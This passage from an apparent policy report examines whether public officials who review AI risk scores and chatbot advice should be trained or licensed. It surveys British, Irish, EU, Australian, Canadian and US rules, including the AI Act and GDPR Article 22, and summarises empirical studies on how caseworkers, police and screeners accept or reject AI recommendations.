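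His objections to certification deserve more weight. He thought bad actors could game it and organisations might hide behind it. He was talking about certified technology, but the same could happen with certified people. If a certified caseworker has only ninety seconds to review a file and opens a baseless investigation, her employer can point to her certificate instead of explaining why she had so little time.

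This risk is greatest when a certificate is easy to get. Staff can pass around the answers to a multiple-choice quiz. A test with unfamiliar files and deliberate errors is much harder to cheat on, but it costs more to write and run, so the government's objection about cost applies here too. According to Parallel Parliament, one member of the Lords committee accepted that its recommendations, including mandatory training, would cost money, but said the committee had thought them through carefully.

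Since then, the Home Office has funded national guidance on the responsible use of AI, including a playbook for police forces, and every chief constable has signed an AI covenant. Signing it commits a force's leadership but does not show how well individual officers can handle an alert.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life had asked for less, and its recommendation on training received even less of a response. In a single sentence, the committee told providers of public services to ensure that employees who work with AI systems "undergo continuous training and education". Like the WRR, the committee wanted staff to keep learning, but it did not say what they should learn.

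The committee included private providers in its recommendation on training, while the other three bodies do not mention them in theirs. If a municipality pays a company to make the first check of its benefit claims, the company's staff may see the risk scores before any official does. A licence that applied only to civil servants would not cover them. The committee also recommended that operators of AI systems must be able to exercise their responsibility "in a meaningful way", which would apply to the company too.

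The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (May 2021) gave the government's views on only some of the recommendations, as Evans noted in a letter to the minister for AI two years later. He asked for an update on recommendations 1 to 8, which were addressed to government and regulators. The recommendation on training, number 15, was addressed to the providers themselves.

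The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) therefore had no need to discuss staff training in its reply, *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards*. It said that departments would have to publish records of their algorithmic tools and promised £10 million for regulators' capabilities.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life also wrote to public bodies and regulators. Its *AI follow up report* summarises what they said they had done, and the committee said it was not assessing AI policy. A recommendation to thousands of separate employers is easy to accept in principle, because no single minister or agency has to show that staff have had the training or that it worked.

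### Irish advice on facial recognition

Ireland's AI Advisory Council recommended something closer to a licence, although it did not use the word. It advised restricting access to any facial recognition system, both to protect privacy and to reduce errors by staff without appropriate training. An untrained officer would then be unable to run a search, whereas a training duty alone would not prevent one until someone noticed that the officer was untrained.

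The council called adequate training in interpreting AI outputs essential, but did not say how to establish that an officer has the necessary skill. The police could meet the council's condition with a certificate of attendance from a one-hour course. They could also require an exam with difficult images, which would turn the access rule into a licence in the strict sense.

The AI Advisory Council also wanted suitably trained judges to handle applications to deploy the system and claims for redress. The Lords committee had included the justice system too, but the Council tied the training to these two kinds of decision. A judge who has to approve a deployment needs to know how often the system picks out the wrong person, and which groups of people it misidentifies most often.

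The council showed how much false match rates can differ between groups of people. The Irish police had referred to an algorithm with 99 percent accuracy in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The council imagined Croke Park, the Dublin stadium, filled with 82,300 people. The algorithm would produce around 10 false matches if they were all European men aged 20 to 35 (a false match rate of 0.00012), and around 584 if they were all West African women (a rate of 0.00710).

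Suppose the person the police are looking for is in the stadium and the system finds them. About 1 match in 11 would then be right in the crowd of European men, and about 1 in 585 in the crowd of West African women. An officer who had learned only that the system is 99 percent accurate would have no reason to be more suspicious of a match from the second crowd.

Good training would deal with this and also cover the conditions in which the rates apply. The figures come from comparing mugshot-style pictures of cooperative subjects in good light. The council expected worse results from CCTV and body cameras, where people turn away or stand in the shade. An officer would need to learn that a match from footage of a dark street is weaker evidence than the published accuracy suggests, even if the system displays it in the same way.

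But the council did not think that a human check would make an inaccurate system safe. It pointed to studies in which the algorithm's suggestions influenced the people checking them, so the check could amplify an error. It therefore advised the government not to buy or deploy facial recognition until independent experts had tested it in realistic Irish conditions. Under this advice, training comes after the system is judged good enough to use. This order is sensible, because an officer working through 584 false matches will make mistakes however well trained.

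The AI Advisory Council's broader recommendations of 2025 are less helpful on staff training. The council urged the government to integrate AI fully into its operations, but its recommendation on AI literacy training was for teachers and other educators. It repeated that facial recognition requires appropriate training. It proposed nothing comparable for officials who assess benefit claims or permit applications, although they would be among the people using AI if the government followed its advice.

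### Training for the people in charge

Ireland's National Economic and Social Council covered those officials in April 2026 and paid as much attention to their superiors, recommending AI training for senior leaders. The secretary to the government chaired the council, and its members included the top civil servants at several departments, so some of them would have to take the training.

For staff who review AI-assisted decisions, the council wanted both training and "workflow design to mitigate automation bias". Combining them makes sense because a caseworker who knows that people tend to follow a score may still follow it if it appears in red at the top of the screen before she has read anything else. The office could reduce that risk by showing her the file before the score.

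The council also called for explicit guidance on when human review is mandatory, who has the final say, and how the person affected can challenge the result. Training is hard to design without those rules. For example, if nobody has decided whether a caseworker may override an AI score on her own authority, a trainer can only tell her to be critical of it.

Senior leaders in the public sector, board members of state bodies and executives in regulated sectors would instead learn mainly how to scrutinise a purchase, weigh opportunities against risks and avoid relying too much on the seller. The council argued that leaders who lack this knowledge may adopt systems they cannot assess or oversee. It wanted the subject included in leadership programmes, board education and the routine work of audit committees. The Dutch ROB had started at the top of the hierarchy for similar reasons, but the Irish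 council combined training for leaders with training for the people who do the checking.

The council did not make any of this compulsory. It called AI literacy a "core expectation" for leaders but stated no consequence for those who fail to meet it. It also proposed periodic assessments of AI literacy, but these would track levels in the population and identify gaps between regions and age groups, without measuring how competent a department's own reviewers are.

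In its discussion of schools and universities, the National Economic and Social Council observed that few AI literacy programmes systematically measure what their students learn. One example it cites is a pilot for more than 340 teachers, which the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, ran with Google's support. In the centre's own evaluation, 96 percent said they had become better at explaining AI concepts and 92 percent felt more confident about discussing AI with students. These are self-assessments, so a course that left people with confident misconceptions could score just as highly.

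Members of the wider public can also be confident with AI without being skilled in it. The council cites a survey in which 52 percent of Irish respondents felt able to use AI tools effectively, while 38 percent believed they had the skills and knowledge to use them appropriately. Only 32 percent had received any AI training, formal or informal.

It also cites research in which people with lower AI literacy were more open to AI, possibly because it seemed magical to them. This matters if an employer judges a course by how much staff use the new tool afterwards. Some staff who learn where the tool fails may use it less, which would be right for some tasks.

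Ireland's Institute of Public Administration, which trains public servants, already runs a one-day AI masterclass for senior leaders and a workshop for operational staff on applying the government's AI guidelines. Since February 2026, people have also been able to take accredited short courses in AI, developed with Microsoft, through the country's 16 education and training boards. These short courses lead to an individual qualification, but they cover general subjects such as machine learning basics, ethical AI and data analysis, not the particular system an official uses.

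The Irish government published its *National Digital and AI Strategy 2030* before the council reported. According to the council, the strategy's actions on AI literacy are awareness campaigns for small businesses, guidance for schools and teachers, and national initiatives to improve the public's basic skills. The government also planned an AI Advisory Unit, which the council expected to help carry out such work. The council thought Ireland's existing initiatives focused too much on specific skills and uses, and it wanted a national strategy with defined competencies and measurable objectives. If the government adopts that idea, the competencies for officials could later serve as the standard for a test.

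The council also reports that Singapore requires AI literacy training for all civil servants, with separate modules for executives. That goes further than anything the council recommended for Ireland. But it is still a requirement to take training, and the council does not mention any exam that officials must pass before working with a particular system.

### How rare individual certification is

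Unlike the WRR, which proposed a licence, the four British and Irish bodies would not require officials to pass an individual test. All four recommend training, but only the Lords committee explicitly called for it to be compulsory. The closest thing to a licence in their advice is the Irish council's condition on access to facial recognition, which covers a single tool that the council did not want the police to deploy yet.

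Advice from four bodies in two neighbouring countries cannot show how rare the idea of licensing AI users is worldwide, and none of the four considered such a licence and rejected it. The British government's arguments about cost and false confidence concerned certified tools. They are relevant to anyone designing a certificate for people, but they don't settle whether to introduce one. Still, the Irish councils reported three and five years after the WRR, when far more officials were using AI, and they too recommended nothing beyond training. This advice can help a government that wants to certify its caseworkers decide what to teach and whom to include, but it contains no worked example of an exam.

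## What the law already requires of public employers

Public employers in the EU already have legal duties over their staff's AI skills, whether or not their government adopts its advisers' proposals. The AI Act sets a light duty covering everyone who works with AI and, from December 2027, a stricter one covering those who oversee high-risk systems. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a rule on automated decisions, under which a poor human review can make a decision unlawful.

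### The general duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It first required organisations that develop or use AI systems to do their best to bring their staff to a "sufficient level of AI literacy". On 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording. Under the new wording, employers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Both versions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

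The article still covers contractors and others who use AI on the employer's behalf. Employers must still take account of what these people already know, the context in which they use the system and the people on whom they use it.

The old wording did not demand a guarantee either, only best efforts, but it did specify a result: a sufficient level of literacy. Suppose a municipality gives its 40 caseworkers a half-day course and then finds that most of them still cannot explain what a risk score of 82 means. Under the old wording, it would have had trouble arguing that it could stop there, because it knew the level was not sufficient. Under the new wording, it can argue that the course was itself a measure to support literacy.

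Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the legislators' reasons for the change. Stakeholders had told them that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation, and data showed that it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators also thought AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions.

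These reasons apply much more to a small shop using a chatbot than to a tax authority scoring a million returns. A small municipality may struggle with the paperwork as a small firm does, but its residents cannot take their benefit claims elsewhere if its staff are badly trained. Legislators could have kept the stricter duty for public bodies, but they relaxed it for everyone.

The European Commission said in *AI Literacy*, a set of answers published in May 2025, that employers did not need a certificate to show they had met the duty and could keep an internal record of training and other initiatives. They also did not have to measure what their employees knew. These answers refer to the old wording, but they should still hold because the amendment made the duty lighter.

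An attendance list alone would be a weak record. The Commission expected employers to work out which AI systems they use, what the risks are and what each group of staff needs to know, and to base their measures on this. A municipality that shows the same one-hour webinar to press officers and benefits caseworkers would find it hard to explain how it had considered the people affected. The Commission also warned that telling staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. Even employees who use ChatGPT only to translate texts or write advertisements should know that it can produce false information.

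Market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems in each member state, have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. The Commission thought a penalty more likely if there was proof that poor training had led to an incident. Public employers may face little risk of a fine, because the Act lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined. The Act gives people who suffer harm no right to compensation, so they have to claim it under other laws.

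### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk. According to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, they are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include public benefits. The Act exempts some systems in these areas that do only minor or preparatory work, but it never exempts systems that profile people, so a model that scores benefit claimants would very probably be high-risk.

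An authority cannot avoid this by having an official make the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines contain no exemption for systems with a human in the loop, according to the legal blog post *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026).

Article 14 concerns the design of these systems, so it applies mainly to the company or public body that develops them. The provider must build the system in such a way that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

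- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The list would be a reasonable outline for a course, but it sets no level of performance.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, as facial recognition can, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm the match separately before the authority acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. That is a large exception, because these authorities are the most likely to use such systems.

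Article 26(2) requires a deployer, such as a ministry or municipality, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer could fail to meet any one of these requirements. A caseworker who has taken a course but cannot recognise a wrong score has training but not competence. If she can recognise it but needs a manager's signature to set it aside, she lacks authority. If she has ninety seconds per file, she arguably lacks support.

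When the legislators relaxed Article 4, they did not change the duty to have competent people oversee high-risk systems. The list of amendments in the European Union's official text contains no change to Article 14 or Article 26. A public employer will therefore have to support the development of AI literacy for most staff, but the people who oversee a high-risk system must be competent. Under Recital 91 of the Act, in the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya provides, this competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The idea of a required level therefore still applies to overseers, although the legislators removed it from Article 4.

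Who counts as an overseer is less clear. A benefits office with 40 caseworkers could name two senior officials as overseers and treat the other 38 as ordinary users, to whom only Article 4 applies. In its 2025 answers, the European Commission described Article 26 more broadly, as a duty to train the staff who deal with the system in practice. This seems the better reading for risk scores, because the caseworker who opens the file is usually the only person who could notice that the score is wrong.

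Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess in writing how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, and they must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This gives the authority a document to check, although an office may not carry out its oversight as well as it describes.

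### When the stricter duty starts

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and many national supervisors were not ready. Until then, a benefits office that uses a risk score must comply with Article 4 but not with Article 26(2).

Some offices may have longer, because the Act has a grace period for high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply. It ends early only if a system's design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in recital 39 that the grace period depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market. If a supplier lawfully sells a scoring system to one municipality in November 2027, another municipality could buy the same model in 2028 and still be covered. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as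 adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

This could be hard to apply if a supplier retrains its model every few months, because someone has to decide when the changes add up to a significant change in design.

### No official measure of competence

The Dutch cabinet expected in 2022 that technical standards would clarify who is suitable to oversee an AI system, but the standards have not yet done so. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had completed one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, so a municipality cannot use it to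 judge whether a caseworker is competent.

Later standards may help public employers only indirectly. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, such as those in Article 14 on design for human oversight. This presumption does not cover a deployer's choice of staff under Article 26.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) have not filled the gap either, because they are about which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow. The Commission has said that this later guidance will touch on AI literacy in connection with human oversight.

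The European Commission has prescribed no curriculum, assessment or certification for the general duty in Article 4, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, published by the think tank interface. Employers can look for ideas in the Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, which contains more than 40 examples, but copying one does not prove compliance. The amended Article 4 also requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Those could eventually give employers something to test against. The Dutch data protection authority's literacy guides do not set a legal standard of competence.

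The provisions discussed here neither require nor forbid individual certificates. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their staff and resources for oversight, so a municipality could decide that only caseworkers who have passed a test may handle files scored by an AI system. If someone challenged its choice of staff, the test results would be much better evidence of competence than an attendance list.

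It is harder to say whether a member state could impose such a test on all its authorities. Article 26 preserves other duties under national law, which suggests that a state could. But the Act is meant to harmonise the rules across the EU, and opponents would probably argue that a national test goes further than the Act allows.

### When a poor review makes a decision unlawful

The GDPR gives public employers a strong reason to care about the quality of human review, although it does not mention AI training. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

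Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on the official's review. Suppose the benefits office stops a man's payments after software gives his file a score of 82. If a caseworker has read his payslips, considered his explanation and could have decided otherwise, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If she clicks "confirm" on every high score, the decision may count as solely automated even though it carries her name. If it does, the office has broken the law unless one of the exceptions applies.

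Dutch law makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task, but not if they are based on profiling. The exception could cover a child benefit payment that a computer calculates from the child's age, but not a decision based on a model's prediction about the claimant. An office that relies on such a model therefore depends heavily on its caseworkers doing a real review.

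The EU's data protection authorities described what such a review involves in guidelines finalised in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority has since published more practical guidance on human intervention.

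Staff competence also mattered in an April 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found too little evidence that they had done more than a symbolic check, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. A public authority could face the same question about its caseworkers. Certificates would help the authority show that they were qualified, but it would also have to show that they had really examined the files.

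In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made superficial review even riskier with a ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If the same reasoning applies to a benefits office where caseworkers almost always follow the score, the score of 82 could itself count as the decision.

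Stopping the claimant's payments clearly has legal effects, so it can fall under Article 22, but it is debatable whether asking him for bank statements affects him significantly enough. Many inquiries that turn out to be baseless may therefore fall outside the article. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it but kept the word "solely", so the quality of the review would still matter.

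The official's review therefore cannot take the scoring system out of the AI Act's high-risk category, though her decision can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR as a result of the review, but only if the review is real.

### Binding rules in Australia, Canada and the United States

Three national governments outside the EU have binding rules on training for their own agencies. Australia's covers the most people. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires agencies to make training in responsible AI use mandatory for all staff. The earlier version only strongly recommended general AI training. An advantage of training all staff is that it would reach officials who do not realise that their files contain an AI score. But training for everyone has to be general, and the policy does not require officials to show that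 they can spot a wrong output.

Canada ties training requirements to the effect of the decision. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal administration, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and amended it in 2025. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding human review. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system at one of four impact levels.

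At level I, where the effects are small and brief, the directive requires no training. At level II, staff must have documentation on how the system is designed and works. At level III, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, they must also complete training courses. At level IV, the courses must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed them.

This is more precise than Article 26(2) of the AI Act, and a department can easily tell whether it has complied. But even at the highest level, the directive requires proof only that staff completed the training, not that they are competent. The training required also depends on how the department answers the questionnaire. If its answers place a benefits system at level II rather than level III, caseworkers may get a manual instead of a course.

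The American rules come closest to requiring a test. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on access to government services. Agencies must ensure that the people who operate such systems have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output and act on it.

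"Assessment" goes beyond what the Canadian and Australian rules require, but the memorandum does not specify an exam, pass mark or certificate. An agency could therefore use only a short quiz at the end of an online course.

The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put its minimum practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office. The memorandum does not automatically bar an official who does badly in the assessment from working with the system, whereas a licence would.

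## How officials handle AI advice, right and wrong

Most of these rules rely on officials to recognise when the AI output they review is wrong. Researchers have tested this ability in civil servants, police officers, child-protection staff and benefits caseworkers. Officials follow AI less blindly than the term "automation bias" suggests, but they also reject a lot of good advice and often cannot tell it from bad. None of these studies compared trained with untrained staff, so they don't show whether training would help.

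### Advice that fits what officials already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

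Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904), so neither showed that people trust machines more than experts. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

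The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers thought the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal. Their test for automation bias was also narrow. A civil servant who followed every prediction regardless of other evidence, whether it came from a person or a machine, would not have counted as biased towards machines, but would still be a poor reviewer.

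Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and adding an explanation did not change their trust.

An officer with good judgement could therefore catch a faulty recommendation, but a prejudiced officer could just as easily reject a fair one. In the benefits office, a caseworker who believes that frequent movers cheat will find a score of 82 convincing for the man who has just moved, but may question the same score for a pensioner who has lived at one address for thirty years. Her agreement in the first case adds little to the score, because she would have suspected the man anyway.

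### A fair system and a discriminatory one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers had 528 people in Germany and Italy add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out.

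Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two of these applicants twelve times, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. 460 of them had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals who used the generic model followed it no less than the others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one, which strongly favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

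However, they often went against the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. On average they earned no more than the group without the AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. An auditor who saw how often they departed from the generic model might have concluded that human oversight was working, even though the model was still shifting their choices against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

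The generic models were also more accurate. In the banking task, the researchers measured the generic model's accuracy at 92 percent and the fair one's at 85 percent, although they had no separate set of applicants to test them on. Officials need to know that accurate advice can still be unlawful, because a reviewer who asks only whether the advice is usually right would have no reason to object to the generic model.

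Thirteen of the participants also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The participants were not officials and were playing for a few euros, but their comments would be familiar in many public offices.

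### Risk scores in child protection and the courts

Staff handling real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Call screeners at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

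For a time, a software fault fed the tool some wrong data, often zeros in place of a record, so some families got the wrong score. This let researchers study how screeners responded to errors without having to plant any. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and only about 30 percent of the rest. Investigating the cases that should have scored higher seems to have been worthwhile, because more than half of those investigations led to services for the family,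 compared with 15 percent of the other investigations in that range.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the screeners caught most errors. The screeners still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations. The recalculated score was also only an estimate of risk, and most of the errors were small.

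The researchers suggested that the screeners succeeded partly because they could look up the original records, including those the tool had misread, and partly because they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The researchers did not know whether staff hired later would do as well, and thought these staff might need training in using the other sources.

A course on the tool apparently does not explain the screeners' success. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes later research in Allegheny, which found that the screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and made a game of figuring it out together. Other research there found that they reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using earlier data, had found no significant change in racial disparities.

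Overrides had the opposite effect in some American courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more often, and the racial gap in detention grew.

A Maryland study looked at sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. For violent offenders, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Reviewers may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, so a benefits office should check separately whether its caseworkers notice scores that are too high and scores that are too low.

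### Chatbots and benefits staff

The tools in Allegheny and the Joint Research Centre's experiment were fairly simple models that produced scores or grades, but an official who uses a chatbot has to judge a fluent answer. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide their claims.

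Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were correct, so the results do not depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Average share of caseworkers' answers that were correct |
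|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot's suggestions helped caseworkers on average, but raising its accuracy above about 80 percent added little. Even with a nearly perfect chatbot, caseworkers got almost a quarter of the questions wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38 percent right without any suggestion, 73 percent after a correct one and about 19 percent after a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions, from 75 percent to about 30 percent, though there were only four of these. Many caseworkers who would have known the answer apparently abandoned it when the chatbot suggested a different one.

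The caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates of its accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They said they followed about 70 percent of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not depend significantly on its quality. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

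The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the test measured what they knew and whether they believed the AI's advice. In an office, they could check the rules if they had time and realised they needed to.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Colorado's labour department with the adjudicators who decide unemployment claims. The researchers built a language model that picked out points to follow up, such as a disagreement between a claimant and a former employer, and drafted questions that the adjudicators could edit. They randomly varied whether adjudicators had the model's help on real past cases, and quality reviewers judged the results.

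Adjudicators liked the model, and the questions they wrote with it were much better than those in the department's old files. But they did no better, and worked no faster, than adjudicators in the trial who didn't use it. Perhaps everyone took more care because they were in a trial. If the department had relied only on a comparison with its old files and a satisfaction survey, it would have credited the model with the whole improvement.

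The model may have made adjudicators' work more consistent. It was an open model that the department could run in its own secure environment, so a stronger one might do better.

### When a person and an AI system do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI was not generative.

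People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread among individual results, with a correction for small samples.

The pair's result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis found both patterns with the same set-up:

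| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI was wrong in 27 cases out of 100. In the bird task, people working with the AI got 17 more answers per 100 right than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. In the hotel review task, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

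If so, caseworkers first need to be good at casework. As AI improves, they also need to learn to step in only where they have knowledge the system lacks.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does when deciding whether to investigate, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks such as writing, pairs seemed to do better (*g* = 0.19), but there were too few results to be sure. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference. The results varied a great deal between experiments, so the averages cannot be used to predict what will happen in a particular benefits office.

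The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Pairs did better when they divided the work, and this time explanations were linked to larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat both links as ideas to test in further experiments.

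The Dutch government cited the 2024 analysis in answers to parliament in April 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The state secretary for digitalisation said that working with AI gives mixed results, with a loss of productivity in tasks that centre on decisions. This is a little misleading, because the analysis measured performance, such as accuracy, rather than productivity. The loss was also relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so it does not mean that officials decide worse with AI than without it.

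In the same set of answers, the state secretary agreed that having people review AI output can limit its risks. The analysis suggests that this depends on whether the reviewer is good at the task. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions, warned that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to avoid responsibility for a system's decisions.

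### Four faults and what a course could change

A caseworker who accepts an AI system's wrong score may not have checked the file, may have checked it but failed to recognize the error, or may have recognized the error and accepted the score anyway. The record of the decision can look the same in all three cases. Caseworkers can also reject good advice, and a course meant to prevent the other mistakes could make this one worse.

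A caseworker is especially likely to skip the payslips when the score confirms what she already suspected. A course could teach her to read the file before she sees the score. Telling her about bias is probably not enough, since the professionals with the generic model had been warned about discrimination and still followed the model's advice.

A course could help most with staff who check the AI's advice but don't know enough to judge it, though much of the course would have to be about benefits rather than AI. The Los Angeles caseworkers who saw no suggestions got only 22 percent of the hardest questions right, so they knew too little to notice a chatbot's mistakes on them. On the easy questions, many caseworkers seem to have known the answer but doubted themselves. Practice with immediate feedback might help them, because it would show them how often they were right to disagree. Caseworkers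 also need to know where the tool gets its data so that they can check the original record, as the screeners in Allegheny did.

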